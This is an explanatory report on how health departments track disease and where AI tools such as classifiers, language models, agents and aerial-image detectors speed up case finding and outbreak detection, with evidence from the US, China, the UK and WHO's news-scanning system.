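# AI in public-health disease surveillance: what changes for health departments, and the risks

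## How do health departments track disease, and where does AI come in?

Public-health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data in order to act on them. Health departments use it to spot outbreaks, to follow known diseases such as influenza and measles from week to week, and to decide where to send vaccines, inspectors or nurses. Most of the data come from ordinary medical care, such as doctors' diagnoses, laboratory results and brief emergency department notes. Artificial intelligence (AI) can read, sort and count these data faster than staff can by hand, and can use them to make forecasts. How much that helps depends on how the data are produced.

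### The path of a single case

The *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) follows an imagined patient with food poisoning. The patient eats contaminated food on day 1, feels sick on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. The doctor sends a sample to a clinical laboratory, which starts testing on day 6 and identifies the germ by day 9. The laboratory should then report the result to the local or state health department, which notifies CDC. The case is now in the official data, but nobody can tell yet whether it is part of an outbreak.

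To find that out, the clinical laboratory ships the bacteria to a public-health laboratory, which can take up to a week. Staff there read the bacteria's DNA through whole-genome sequencing, which takes another 2 to 10 days. On day 22 state officials add the result to PulseNet, a national laboratory network that CDC coordinates. On day 23 CDC scientists compare it with other recent results. A close genetic match suggests that several people got sick from the same source. Shipping and sequencing account for about half of the 23 days, and software that handles reports faster would not shorten either by much.

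For other diseases, the delays occur at different stages. *Malaria reporting timeliness analysis and factors associated with delayed notification, 2018–2022, Nepal* found a median of five days from first symptoms to diagnosis and zero days from diagnosis to notification. Health workers sent about 85% of notifications within 24 hours, so nearly all of the delay came before diagnosis. In the Philippines, *Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic* found that COVID-19 results came back a median of 3 days after symptoms began, while regional health offices learned of severe respiratory infections after 20. The second figure comes from a sentinel system, in which only selected sites report. The two measurements end at slightly different points, but transport clearly mattered, since COVID-19 samples typically reached the laboratory on the day of collection, while the severe-infection samples took a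 week.

Reporting delays also depend on whether officials know about an outbreak. When chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, broke out in the Italian region of Lazio in 2017, patients who fell ill before officials detected the outbreak entered the data a median of 33 days after their first symptoms. The median was 8 days for those who fell ill afterwards, according to *Reporting delays of chikungunya cases during the 2017 outbreak in Lazio region*. Investigators found early cases by looking back, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, nearly half of the patients fell ill before officials detected the outbreak.

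Such delays let a disease spread. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, CDC, 2001) cites a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the patient to infect others and for those people to infect more.

Many infections are never reported to health departments. In *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation*, a handbook from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues (2014) sort infected people into four groups: diagnosed and reported, diagnosed but not reported, ill but not diagnosed, and without symptoms. Under-ascertainment means that infections are never diagnosed, and underreporting means that diagnosed infections are never reported to the health department.

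Health departments can receive reports of most diagnosed cases and still miss most infections. Suppose 1,000 people catch an infection. Of these, 300 have no symptoms, 500 feel ill but are never diagnosed, and 200 are diagnosed. Doctors and laboratories report 160 of the 200. The reporting rate is 80%, but ascertainment, the share of infections that end up in the data, is only 16%. That share also differs between groups of people, which can skew the data. National estimates have to correct for these gaps. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, for instance, starts from observed illnesses and adjusts for the biases in those counts.

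### Signal, verification, response

In the summer of 2026, the same chain operated nationally during a *Salmonella* outbreak that investigators linked to jalapeño peppers from Mexico. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) reported 345 cases as of August 4, 431 as of August 19 and 488 in its final count on October 2. The most recent illness in the August 4 data had begun on July 20, so the first public count was about two weeks behind. People continued to fall ill until late August. CDC thought the true number was much higher than 488 because many people recover without being tested.

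A signal is an unchecked report or change in the data that may point to an outbreak. Verification means using calls, visits and laboratory tests to find out whether the outbreak is real. The response is whatever officials or companies then do to stop people getting sick.

Here the signal was a cluster of *Salmonella* illnesses that state officials and CDC had both noticed. To verify it, interviewers asked patients what they had eaten, and 281 of 308 named a Mexican-style restaurant. Investigators found 36 clusters, each made up of patients from different households who had eaten at the same branch of the restaurant chains Chipotle or Qdoba. Sequencing showed that the patients' bacteria were closely related. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees most food, began tracing ingredients back through suppliers on July 22, as AP (2026) reported, and arrived at one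 grower in Sinaloa, Mexico.

The response began before the investigation was complete. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Salmonella* (2026), Chipotle began switching suppliers for the affected restaurants on July 20, two days before the federal tracing started. Qdoba stopped using jalapeños on July 28, and by August 5 the importer had agreed to a recall. No one found *Salmonella* on a pepper from that supply. When FDA inspectors visited a Mexican distributor, it had no jalapeños left to sample, and swabs of the surroundings tested negative. The evidence against the peppers consisted of interviews, DNA matches and delivery records. Verification often ends with enough evidence to act on but some questions still open.

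### Kinds of surveillance

Case reports of this sort are part of indicator-based surveillance, the routine counting of defined diseases or symptoms reported by clinics and laboratories. The counts depend heavily on the case definition, the rule for what qualifies as a case. *Post-Pandemic Resurgence of Pertussis in Southeastern Romania, 2024* examined 326 confirmed cases of pertussis, or whooping cough. Laboratory tests confirmed only 89 of them. The other 237 counted as confirmed because Romania's definition accepts the treating doctor's diagnosis, so a stricter definition would have given a much lower count for the same patients.

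Event-based surveillance is the search for unusual health events in reports of any kind, such as news, rumours and official notices. It needs no case definition, so it can start from a local radio item about unexplained deaths in a village. This makes it useful for new diseases and for places with few laboratories, but somebody has to sift through a great deal of irrelevant material.

Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms recorded at emergency visits before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. If the patient in CDC's example had gone to an emergency department, the visit would have appeared in the data on day 5, four days before the laboratory result, even if the doctor had ordered no test. But a record of vomiting doesn't identify the disease, since vomiting has many causes.

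Wastewater monitoring tracks disease without relying on clinic visits. Laboratories measure genetic material from viruses or bacteria in sewage, so the sample includes people who feel well or stay at home. The results can show that a pathogen is present in a community and whether its level is rising, but not who is ill. Estimating the number of infections from a concentration requires assumptions about how much each person sheds and how much rain or industrial water dilutes the flow. Wastewater monitoring also misses homes without a sewer connection.

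### Who holds authority

In the United States, state laws and regulations mainly determine which diseases doctors and laboratories must report, though some local rules also apply. CDC's weekly disease tables use separate codes for "no reported cases", for data that a jurisdiction could not send or CDC could not process, and for diseases that the jurisdiction's law does not make reportable. An empty cell may therefore be the result of a law or a computer fault, even where the disease is present.

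Local departments usually make the calls and visits, although in some states the state agency does. *From Tick to Test* reports that the national case-reporting system includes about 3,000 health departments and covers around 120 conditions. CDC agrees on standard case definitions with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, the professional body for people who run state surveillance, but states send their data to CDC voluntarily. CDC normally joins an investigation inside a state at the state's invitation. Federal agencies have stronger powers over borders, spread between states, and food and drugs. A national AI model can therefore use only the data that thousands of separate offices collect and choose to send.

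The International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement that covers nearly every country, require each country to maintain the capacity to detect, assess and report dangerous events. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event might become an international emergency. They consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If an event meets at least two of these criteria, the country must notify WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask a government to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. Event-based surveillance therefore has a formal place in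 the rules.

### How to judge a surveillance system

German and colleagues set out nine attributes for evaluating surveillance, and Brazil and colleagues added formulas and indicators for European use. The same criteria apply to AI tools and older methods. Six measures matter most for AI tools.

| Measure | Meaning | One way to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of real outbreaks or cases that a system flags | Outbreaks detected, divided by outbreaks that occurred |
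| Positive predictive value | The share of a system's alarms that turn out to be real | Real outbreaks, divided by all alarms |
| Timeliness | The speed between steps in the chain | Days from first symptoms to notification |
| Completeness | How many fields in the records contain data, and how many diagnosed cases have a record | Percentage of required fields left blank |
| Representativeness | How well the recorded cases match the real ones by time, place and person | Share of the population that the system covers |
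| Cost in staff time | The work of collecting, editing, analysing and sharing the data | Hours worked per year, multiplied by pay |

Some fields in a database can be far more complete than others. In Brazil and colleagues' example of European HIV data for 2009, 99% of records contained the patient's age, but only 27% contained the CD4 count, a blood measure of how far the infection has weakened the immune system. In the Romanian pertussis records, the probable place of infection was unknown for 420 of 452 patients. A model trained on such records could learn a lot about patients' ages but very little about where they caught the disease.

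Representativeness is harder to check because not all real cases are on record. Stobbe (2026) reported in *Jalapeños linked to a US salmonella outbreak* that most of the first 345 people in the outbreak lived in Minnesota and Colorado. Most of the contaminated peppers may have gone there, or those states may test and interview more thoroughly than others. The counts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

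Improving one measure often worsens another. If a department lowers its alarm threshold, it catches more outbreaks but also gets more false alarms, which staff must spend time investigating. Sensitivity rises, while positive predictive value tends to fall. In a later supplement to the guidelines, CDC cautioned that the usefulness of systems for detecting outbreaks early was not yet established and that investigating false alarms could be expensive.

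Extra staff time can still be worth the money. German and colleagues describe a 1983 programme in Kentucky in which health workers actively asked for reports of hepatitis A, a liver infection. The programme cost $3,764 in staff time and $535 in telephone bills. The workers found nine cases that the ordinary system would have missed, and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. That is about $480 per extra case found, or $610 per case prevented, in the prices of the time. The example is small, but health departments ought to compare any new tool with what they could achieve by spending the same money on people making calls.

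German and colleagues point out that a surveillance system can track a trend even if it misses many cases, as long as the share it detects stays about the same over time. A new laboratory test or a burst of publicity can raise that share, and the count then rises without any change in the disease.

### Four kinds of tool

Statistical detectors of unusual counts are the oldest of the automated tools, and many people would not call them AI. A detector compares today's count with the count expected from past data. If emergency departments in a county usually see 40 stomach complaints a day, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 6, a simple rule might raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 58. Better versions adjust for weekends, seasons and holidays. Detectors work after cases have been counted, and they produce a signal that does not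 explain the rise.

Machine-learning classifiers work a step earlier, when records are turned into counts. People label a set of past records, for example marking which emergency notes describe a stomach illness, and the program learns which words and combinations of words go with each label. It can then sort thousands of new records. CDC uses machine learning to look for patterns in emergency-department data as they arrive, and says this has led to faster responses to outbreaks, though it gives no figures. Related methods predict a number instead of a label. Some of the teams that send influenza forecasts to CDC use these methods, which work from finished counts at the end of the surveillance process.

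Large language models are AI models trained on large amounts of text, and they can read, sort, summarise and write text. A classifier needs labelled examples for each new task, but a language model can often work from a plain-language instruction, such as "list every food the patient mentions in this interview". This makes language models suited to the parts of the chain where information is still in sentences: doctors' notes, interview transcripts, news reports in many languages, and the summaries that staff write at the end. Their main weakness is that they can produce fluent statements that the source does not support, so someone has to check important outputs against the original.

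Research on early warning has been slow to adopt these newer models. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) reviewed 67 studies published since 2018. Its table of methods lists many classifiers and forecasting models, including an Italian system that used food-safety audits and human case data to warn of *Salmonella* outbreaks. Only one entry in the table mentions large language models, and none mentions AI agents. The review used one search engine, and many of the 67 studies are themselves reviews or proposals, so it is a better guide to what researchers have tried than to what works in a health department.

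AI agents are systems that use software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Most use a language model to choose the next action. Given a new laboratory report, an agent might look up the patient's earlier records, open a case file, request a missing address from the clinic and draft the interview questions. The file then doesn't have to wait between steps for a person to pick it up. But an agent's mistake can have larger consequences than a classifier mislabeling a record, which puts one count off by one. An agent that matches a report to the wrong patient may fill in the file, contact the clinic and schedule the interview before anyone checks the match.

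## Where does AI speed up case finding and outbreak investigation?

AI saves the most time where staff would otherwise read records, copy details into forms or search through maps. But a department can save hundreds of staff hours without finding an outbreak any earlier, for example when the first patients wait a week to see a doctor. Most published figures for these tools measure accuracy, staff time or reporting time, and very few measure whether outbreaks are detected earlier.

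### From a doctor's note to a possible case

Suppose a doctor in China types, "Fever for three days, sore wrists and knees, no rash, back from Foshan on Tuesday." The patient might have chikungunya, but several things have to happen before the official data includes this as a possible case.

The program first extracts symptoms, dates, places and test results from the text. It also has to determine whether the patient has each problem mentioned, a task researchers call assertion detection. A simple keyword search would count "no rash", "mother had dengue" and "rule out measles", even though the patient may not have any of these problems. Laboratory reports are usually easier because the germ and the result often have their own fields.

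Next, the program translates the words into standard codes, so that "sore knees" and "arthralgia" count as the same symptom. Many systems use ICD-10, a WHO list of diseases and symptoms in which chikungunya has the code A92.0.

The program then compares the coded facts with the case definition. In *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章*, a set of reports for the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, Liu (2026) describes a hospital in Zhejiang province where a reviewer rejected some syphilis cases. The patients had tested positive in checks before surgery, but a confirmed case requires positive results for two kinds of antibody. Software can apply this rule instantly if both results are in the record.

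Linking joins the records of one person, so that a patient who visits two hospitals is counted once. The program may merge two patients who share a name, or count one patient twice if a clerk misspells the name. Linking can also connect the records of different people. Liu (2026), in *在湖北疾控的“神经末梢”，AI正实时预警传染病*, gives an example from Hubei province in which five pupils go to five hospitals on a Friday evening, and each hospital diagnoses one case of influenza. No hospital has a reason to raise an alarm, and the pupils' teacher doesn't know about the cases. The provincial platform compares the five records with education data, finds that the pupils are in the same class, and alerts the school and the local disease-control centre.

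Finally, a clinician or an epidemiologist has to confirm the case. In August 2026 a doctor at a small clinic in Yichang, also in Hubei, saw a patient with a fever and a cough who had recently had mosquito bites. The doctor scanned a code with a phone, and the district disease-control centre had the report within a minute. Staff there called the doctor. The patient had no joint pain, muscle pain or rash and had not left the city, where neither chikungunya nor dengue was spreading. Another hospital later diagnosed influenza, and the staff could see that result on the provincial platform and close the case without a visit. The doctor noticed the risk, and shared records let officials resolve it quickly, so AI contributed little in this case.

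### China's national software

China runs much of this process nationally. Its National Disease Control and Prevention Administration commissioned a program that hospitals connect to their record systems. The program collects data automatically and uses AI models to interpret information about infectious diseases in electronic records. More than 50,000 medical institutions now use it.

Huanghe Hospital in Tianjin installed the software in December 2024. When a patient tests positive for a germ, the software shows the doctor the patient's details and a reminder to complete the diagnosis. It then prompts the hospital's prevention department to make a final check. Once the department confirms the case, city and national authorities can see the report at the same time. Doctors there used to write each patient's name, sex, workplace and address on a paper card, and in autumn and winter a doctor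 might see more than a hundred patients a day. The software now fills in most of the form.

AI also saves time at small hospitals. In the Hubei township of Qixingtai, hospital staff used to check every outpatient and inpatient record by hand each day for missed cases. They had to read many records to look for very few cases, as the hospital reported only eight cases of notifiable disease in the first half of 2026.

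The main national result is faster reporting. In Xinhua's *China turns to smart detection for earlier infectious disease warnings* (2026), Sun Yang, the agency's deputy head, said the software had helped cut the average time between diagnosis and report from 5.2 hours to 3.7. Sun also said, as Liu reported, that missed and duplicate reports had become less common, but gave no numbers.

A program that fills in forms could plausibly save 90 minutes. But the saving comes only after diagnosis, and it makes little difference for a patient who has already been ill for five days. Sun's figures also came without the years, hospitals or diseases they cover, or a comparison with hospitals that lacked the software. Other things changed too, including China's infectious-disease law, which the legislature revised in April 2025, making monitoring and early warning a legal duty.

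The starting figure is also uncertain. Xinhua's *National health response teams capable of covering all provincial regions of China* (2023), published a year before Huanghe Hospital installed the software, quoted another senior official as saying that infectious diseases could already be reported in four hours on average. If both officials were measuring the same thing, reporting has become only about 20 minutes faster since then, though they may well have used different definitions.

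Some of the software's prompts come before diagnosis, where more time can be saved. At another Tianjin hospital, a patient came in with fatigue and nausea, and the system recommended hepatitis B tests based on the patient's liver results. Such prompts could bring diagnoses forward by weeks if doctors test patients they would otherwise have sent home. The reporting figure would not show this gain because it measures time from diagnosis.

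Local studies of similar systems give some evidence on missed cases. *闭环管理机制驱动的智慧化传染病监控系统的实践与应用* describes a hospital in Guangzhou that built its own monitoring system. The share of cases that went unreported fell from 12.82% before the trial to 8.78%, or about one in eleven, between April 2023 and December 2024. *传染病预警多点触发系统的设计与实现* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 121,000 reminders to doctors and more than 54,000 new case reports in the city of Hefei, though doctors would probably have sent some of those reports anyway. One of the study's four authors works for iFlytek, a Chinese AI company.

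Officials also point to falling disease. Zhejiang recorded 17% fewer public-health emergencies in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and 25% fewer people fell ill in them. Such numbers vary from year to year for many reasons, so they are weak evidence of the software's effect.

In Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, parents of 260,000 pupils request sick leave through a phone app, and the system looks for classes with unusual numbers of fevers, coughs or stomach complaints. This can help catch outbreaks early because a parent's request can arrive before any doctor has seen the child. The district credits the system with preventing about 6,000 infections a year, but it has not offered a comparison with a similar district, and infections were changing anyway after China lifted its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022.

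### Shanghai's search for unexplained pneumonia

SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2019 both first appeared as pneumonia that doctors could not explain. In 2024 Shanghai began building a system to find such cases sooner. One AI agent picks out the important features of a patient's record in about 30 seconds, and others assess the risk, classify the report and help with the investigation. The system uses more than 20 warning signs, including clusters in a family or workplace and travel to an affected area.

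Between October 2025 and September 2026, the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 medical institutions and flagged more than 1,700 of them as possible public-health risks. Investigators ruled out unexplained pneumonia in all of the flagged cases.

One alert in December 2025 concerned three pneumonia patients in nearby buildings of the same housing compound. Gu, Xu and Li (2026), in *用好“数智”技术 让传染病监测预警网更灵敏*, report that the patients had no close contact or shared exposure. Investigators closed the case within 24 hours.

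The official accounts do not fully agree. Gu and colleagues reported more than 1,300 flagged cases and said staff dealt with all of them within 24 hours. Five days later, Liu reported 1,700, with first laboratory results within 24 hours and initial investigations taking an average of three days. The reports may use different cut-off dates and definitions of a finished case.

The results do show that the system can pick out a manageable list from more pneumonia cases than staff could read. It flagged fewer than 1% of the cases, or about five a day in a city of roughly 25 million people. None of the flagged cases was unexplained pneumonia, but staff could keep up with the alarms.

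The results cannot show whether the system would catch the next SARS because, as far as anyone knows, Shanghai had no such outbreak during those months. A system that would miss every outbreak could have produced the same zero. Officials could test the system by inserting disguised records from the early weeks of a past outbreak and checking whether and when it flagged them. They could also have doctors review a sample of the roughly 218,000 cases that it did not flag.

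The city's comparison with the past doesn't settle whether AI sped up investigations either. During the set-up phase in 2024, staff took an average of seven days to get from an alert to a closed case, which officials compared with the 25 days a bird flu outbreak took in 2013. An average of many alerts is hard to compare with one serious outbreak, especially if most of the alerts were harmless.

Figures from the trading city of Yiwu come closer to measuring earlier detection. Doctors at its small clinics can use an online AI platform to report feverish patients who have been in countries with outbreaks. By the end of July 2026, the clinics had registered 480,000 patient visits that year, sent more than 500 alerts and found five people with mosquito-borne infections, according to Liu (2026), in *义乌如何扛住感染性疾病外防输入压力*. The average number of visits suspected patients needed fell from 1.16 to 1.03,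 which should mean that clinics isolate people sooner.

But Yiwu also sent clinics weekly reminders, inspected them monthly and made unannounced checks, any of which could explain the change. A printed card also helped in May 2026, when a trader from the Democratic Republic of the Congo came to a Yiwu clinic with a fever shortly after WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola. The card showed the trader where to go, and health workers had isolated the trader by the time disease-control staff arrived. Tests found a mosquito-borne infection, not Ebola.

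### How well do language models read public-health text?

None of these Chinese figures show how accurately the software reads text. The UK Health Security Agency, the national body for infectious-disease threats, measured this for language models. Its study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (Harris, Laurence and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 downloadable models on 16 tasks, with written instructions but no worked examples. Three of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, tested on 11 of the tasks, got similar results. Models released since 2024 would probably score higher, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

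The study uses F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value (P) and sensitivity (S): F1 = 2PS / (P + S). A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 50% would score 64%. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that ranked highest overall among the downloadable ones.

| Text | Task | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Decide whether the review describes a possible stomach illness | 94% |
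| Patient registration forms | Work out the country of birth | 92% |
| Restaurant reviews | List the symptoms | 90% |
| Restaurant reviews | List the foods | 89% |
| Sentences from medical papers | Tell claims of cause from claims of correlation | 62% |
| Questionnaires for contacts of mpox patients | Classify the type of contact | 53% |
| Long medical articles | List the drugs involved in a bad reaction | 34% |

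In the restaurant test, the best models correctly judged whether a review described stomach illness about 94% of the time. A simple keyword search would have flagged every review, because even those that did not describe illness contained at least one word associated with it.

The models did much worse at classifying contacts. For that task, each model had to apply a detailed set of rules from its instructions to imitation questionnaire answers written by GPT-4. This is the task most like matching a patient to a case definition, which can change during an outbreak. Most models improved by more than 10 percentage points when Harris and colleagues added ten worked examples to the instructions, which a department could easily do too.

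With long articles, the models often extracted too many phrases or cut them off in the wrong place. Some other errors were only in format, such as giving an explanation when the researchers had asked for "yes" or "no". A department could fix many of those with better instructions or a short clean-up program.

The test measured accuracy, not time saved or outbreaks found earlier, and it included no doctors' notes about patients. It did show that a health agency can run such models on its own computers, which matters when confidential records must stay on site. Compressing the 70-billion-parameter Llama models to use about 70% less memory lowered their scores by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

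Later studies used real clinical notes. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Jhingoer and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to decide which patients at a Rotterdam hospital were eligible for further HIV testing. The paper reports high accuracy and few missed patients. A tool like this could lead to earlier diagnoses because it selects people for a test they have not had, but the study measured how well the model selected patients, not whether they were diagnosed earlier.

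*Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) describes a tool that combines written rules with older neural networks to find symptoms of long COVID. The researchers developed and tested it on 160 notes from 11 US health systems. The tool worked well overall but had weaknesses specific to individual sites. A department that receives notes from many hospitals should therefore test a tool on notes from each of them, and again when the notes change, for instance because doctors have started using AI to write them.

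### Emergency departments in the United States

CDC gives no accuracy figures for the machine learning in its National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which analyses emergency-department data. The most useful published figures are in *Chief complaint classification with recurrent neural networks* (Lee et al., 2019), which tested two neural networks and two simpler programs based on which words appear. The researchers trained all four on 3.6 million records to predict which group of diagnoses each visit belonged to.

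All the programs had F1 scores above 96% when they had access to the discharge diagnosis. With only the chief complaint, the brief text about why the patient came in, their scores ranged from 39% to 47%. The best program scored 79% for alcohol-related disorders but only 15% for influenza.

Much of that gap is probably due to missing information. A patient with influenza usually arrives complaining of a fever or a cough, and no program can recover a diagnosis that the recorded complaint does not contain. Newer language models have the same problem if they are given only those few words. The discharge diagnosis contains more information but comes later.

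The data can still be useful when scores for individual diseases are low, because a sudden rise in visits for fever and cough is worth investigating whatever the cause. But the study measured how well programs classify single visits, so it does not show whether better classification would have revealed any outbreak sooner.

### Finding cooling towers from the air

AI can also help after a department has detected an outbreak. Legionnaires' disease is a severe pneumonia that kills about one in ten patients. The *Legionella* bacteria that cause it can grow in cooling towers, the large units, often on rooftops, that cool buildings by evaporating water. The towers' fans can spread contaminated droplets over long distances. Most US cities have no register of these towers, so investigators have to look for them in aerial photographs. CDC's *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers* warns that long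 searches can cause eye strain and fatigue.

TowerScout, a tool from CDC and the University of California, Berkeley, automates the search for cooling towers in Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations. It divides the area into overlapping images and gives each object it detects a probability of being a cooling tower. It rejects objects below 0.25, accepts those at 0.65 or above, and uses a second model to examine the ones in between (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024, *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires’ disease outbreak investigations*).

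In test images from New York and Philadelphia, the tool found 95% of the visible cooling towers, and 90% of the objects it marked were cooling towers. It was less accurate in places that were not in its training data. In Boston it found 92% of the towers, but about one in five of its marks was wrong. In Athens, Georgia, it found 87%, though that test included only 61 towers. The tool sometimes marked water towers and patio umbrellas as cooling towers, and it cannot find towers that have side-mounted fans or are under a roof.

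The researchers also timed TowerScout on 45 blocks of Manhattan. It finished in 7.6 seconds and marked 351 possible towers. Four epidemiologists averaged 84 minutes each and marked between 269 and 375. HHS's *TowerScout*, the tool's entry in the US government's inventory of AI uses, repeats the resulting claim that the tool is about 600 times faster than people.

CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease* reports a smaller speedup, with identification time falling 98%, from four hours to five minutes. CDC does not specify the size of the area or how it measured the times. The five minutes may include a person checking the results, which the 7.6 seconds did not. CDC also reports a total saving of more than 280 hours of investigators' time a year, or about seven working weeks for one person.

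All of these figures measure staff time. By February 2024 the tool had assisted at least 24 investigations in 12 states, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether those investigations found contaminated towers sooner or prevented infections. A quicker search could well do both, since a contaminated tower keeps infecting people until someone cleans it.

How much TowerScout helps depends on what else the investigation involves. In Napa County, California, investigators looked into a 2022 outbreak by searching aerial images, visiting sites and calling businesses and maintenance companies. *Large Community Outbreak of Legionnaires Disease Potentially Associated with a Cooling Tower* lists nine possible sources within a mile of the centre of the cluster: seven cooling towers, a decorative fountain and a machine that sprays mist on vegetables. TowerScout looks only for the towers. It can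 save far more searching in a dense city, but investigators may then have hundreds of towers to check, and an aerial photograph cannot show which contain *Legionella*.

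## Can AI find outbreaks in news, radio and social media?

AI can find outbreaks in public reports, sometimes weeks before an official notice appears, but only after somebody has noticed the illness and talked about it. On December 30, 2019, HealthMap, a news-scanning service at Boston Children's Hospital, raised an automatic alert about pneumonia in Wuhan. BlueDot, a Canadian company, warned its clients the next day. By then, doctors in Wuhan had recognised the cluster, and a notice from the city's health commission had leaked online. The programs found the news soon after it became public, but people had been falling ill for weeks.

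More than half of WHO's member states now use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system WHO developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Public health round-up*, a notice in WHO's journal, lists more than 110 countries and about 30 organisations as users. WHO launched version 2.0, which relies more on AI, in Berlin on October 13, 2025. Boston University runs a smaller system, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON), in which AI sifts informal reports and specialists review them before publishing them publicly. Some US states also rely on BEACON and BlueDot.

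### From a radio item to a signal

In an invented example, a radio station in a mining town reports in Swahili that thirteen people have fallen ill with fever and vomiting, that four have died, and that nurses at the clinic are afraid to come to work. Two days later, a newspaper in the provincial capital repeats the story but reports five deaths. Several things have to go right before a health official in another city reads about it.

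EIOS can pick up a report of an outbreak only if it monitors the source that published or broadcast it. It monitors around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. Some countries have far fewer sources on the list than others. Radio is useful because in many rural areas local news never appears in writing. EIOS version 2.0 can automatically transcribe and translate broadcasts, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system*.

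Transcription turns the speech into Swahili text, and translation turns that into English. Small errors can do a lot of damage. In Swahili, thirteen ("kumi na tatu") and fifteen ("kumi na tano") are easy to confuse on a noisy recording. A misheard town name could put the illness in the wrong district. The official who reads the English version can't notice either mistake without going back to the audio.

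The next step is to filter items for relevance. EIOS sorts them into more than 600 categories, such as diseases, symptoms and public-health measures, largely by keyword. But "fever" also matches an article about election fever, while a report of "a strange sickness" may match no disease. *EpiGator* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that applies keywords first and then has a language model judge whether each remaining article concerns an ongoing outbreak. This costs less than running the model on every article, but articles that the keywords exclude never reach the model.

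Once an article has passed the filter, software has to extract the disease, place, date and number of cases. JRC has published unusually detailed accuracy figures for this step. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which three downloadable language models read Disease Outbreak News, WHO's archive of more than 3,000 outbreak reports since 1996. Each model reads every new report separately, with instructions to answer "None" if a fact is missing. The software then records the most common answer, so if two models find 15 cases and the third finds 17, the database records 15. Before comparing disease names, the software uses a dictionary of synonyms, based partly on similarity of meaning, to match terms such as "dengue" and "breakbone fever" that refer to the same disease.

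The researchers tested this method on 171 reports that experts had already annotated by hand.

| Item | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| Date | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| Disease | 79% | 99% | 85% |
| Number of confirmed cases | 79% | 59% | 66% |

The published F1 scores for disease and for case numbers are slightly lower than the values calculated from precision and recall, which are about 88% and 68%. Case numbers have the lowest score either way, and the models missed about four in ten of them.

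A country's name is usually in the headline, but case counts are harder to extract because one report may give suspected and confirmed cases, this week's cases and the running total, and separate figures for a province and the whole country. Dates cause similar trouble. For example, WHO published a report on Nipah virus in India on May 31, 2018, but the model extracted May 19 as the date of the outbreak itself.

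How much these errors matter depends on what the department does with the output. An official who learns that people in a district may have Nipah virus will make a phone call whether the report lists 15 cases or 17. Errors matter much more to a program that draws an epidemic curve from the extracted counts. When Consoli and colleagues added up their extracted cases of MERS, a severe respiratory disease, in Saudi Arabia, the yearly totals followed WHO's official figures only loosely. The match improved when they left out 2013, possibly because early reports had mixed suspected cases with confirmed ones.

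Current models would probably do better. Moving from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama 3 raised the F1 score for case numbers from 55% to 65%. Voting helped much less, as the three models together did not beat Llama 3 alone by as much as two points on any item. But most news is harder to read than a carefully edited report, and a machine transcript of a radio programme is harder still. In July 2026, JRC's *The Digital Health Perspectives* described models specially trained on EIOS data, but presented the resulting tools as prototypes. It warned that language models are slow to take in new knowledge, which is a problem when the task is to notice something new.

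The system then groups reports about the same event. EpiGator does this by comparing the extracted disease, place and date, and writes one summary for each group. In the invented example, the radio item and the newspaper article should become a single event with a rising number of deaths. If the two spell the town differently, the system may list two events. It may also merge outbreaks in neighbouring districts into one, which would hide the spread of the disease. Good grouping also stops copies of one agency story on fifty websites from looking like independent reports.

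Finally, a person has to decide whether the event deserves attention. At the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public-health institute, an officer reads the EIOS items each weekday morning and selects those that meet any of the four criteria in the International Health Regulations or are attracting a lot of attention in the German media. The officer then checks official sources, and colleagues decide at a daily meeting whether to report the event. BEACON's staff can publish a "request for information" to tell readers about an unconfirmed event and ask what they know. People at this stage also have to watch for hoaxes and reports fabricated with AI.

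*Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa* divides event-based surveillance into detection, triage, verification, risk assessment and alert. Scanning software is used mostly for detection and triage. For verification, it can look for an official statement, but it cannot visit the clinic or take a blood sample.

### How many articles are worth reading?

The Robert Koch Institute tested what a longer list of sources would add. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty read items from the usual 56 sources while an evaluator read everything from a list of more than 1,000 medical, official, scientific and charity sources (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026, *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*).

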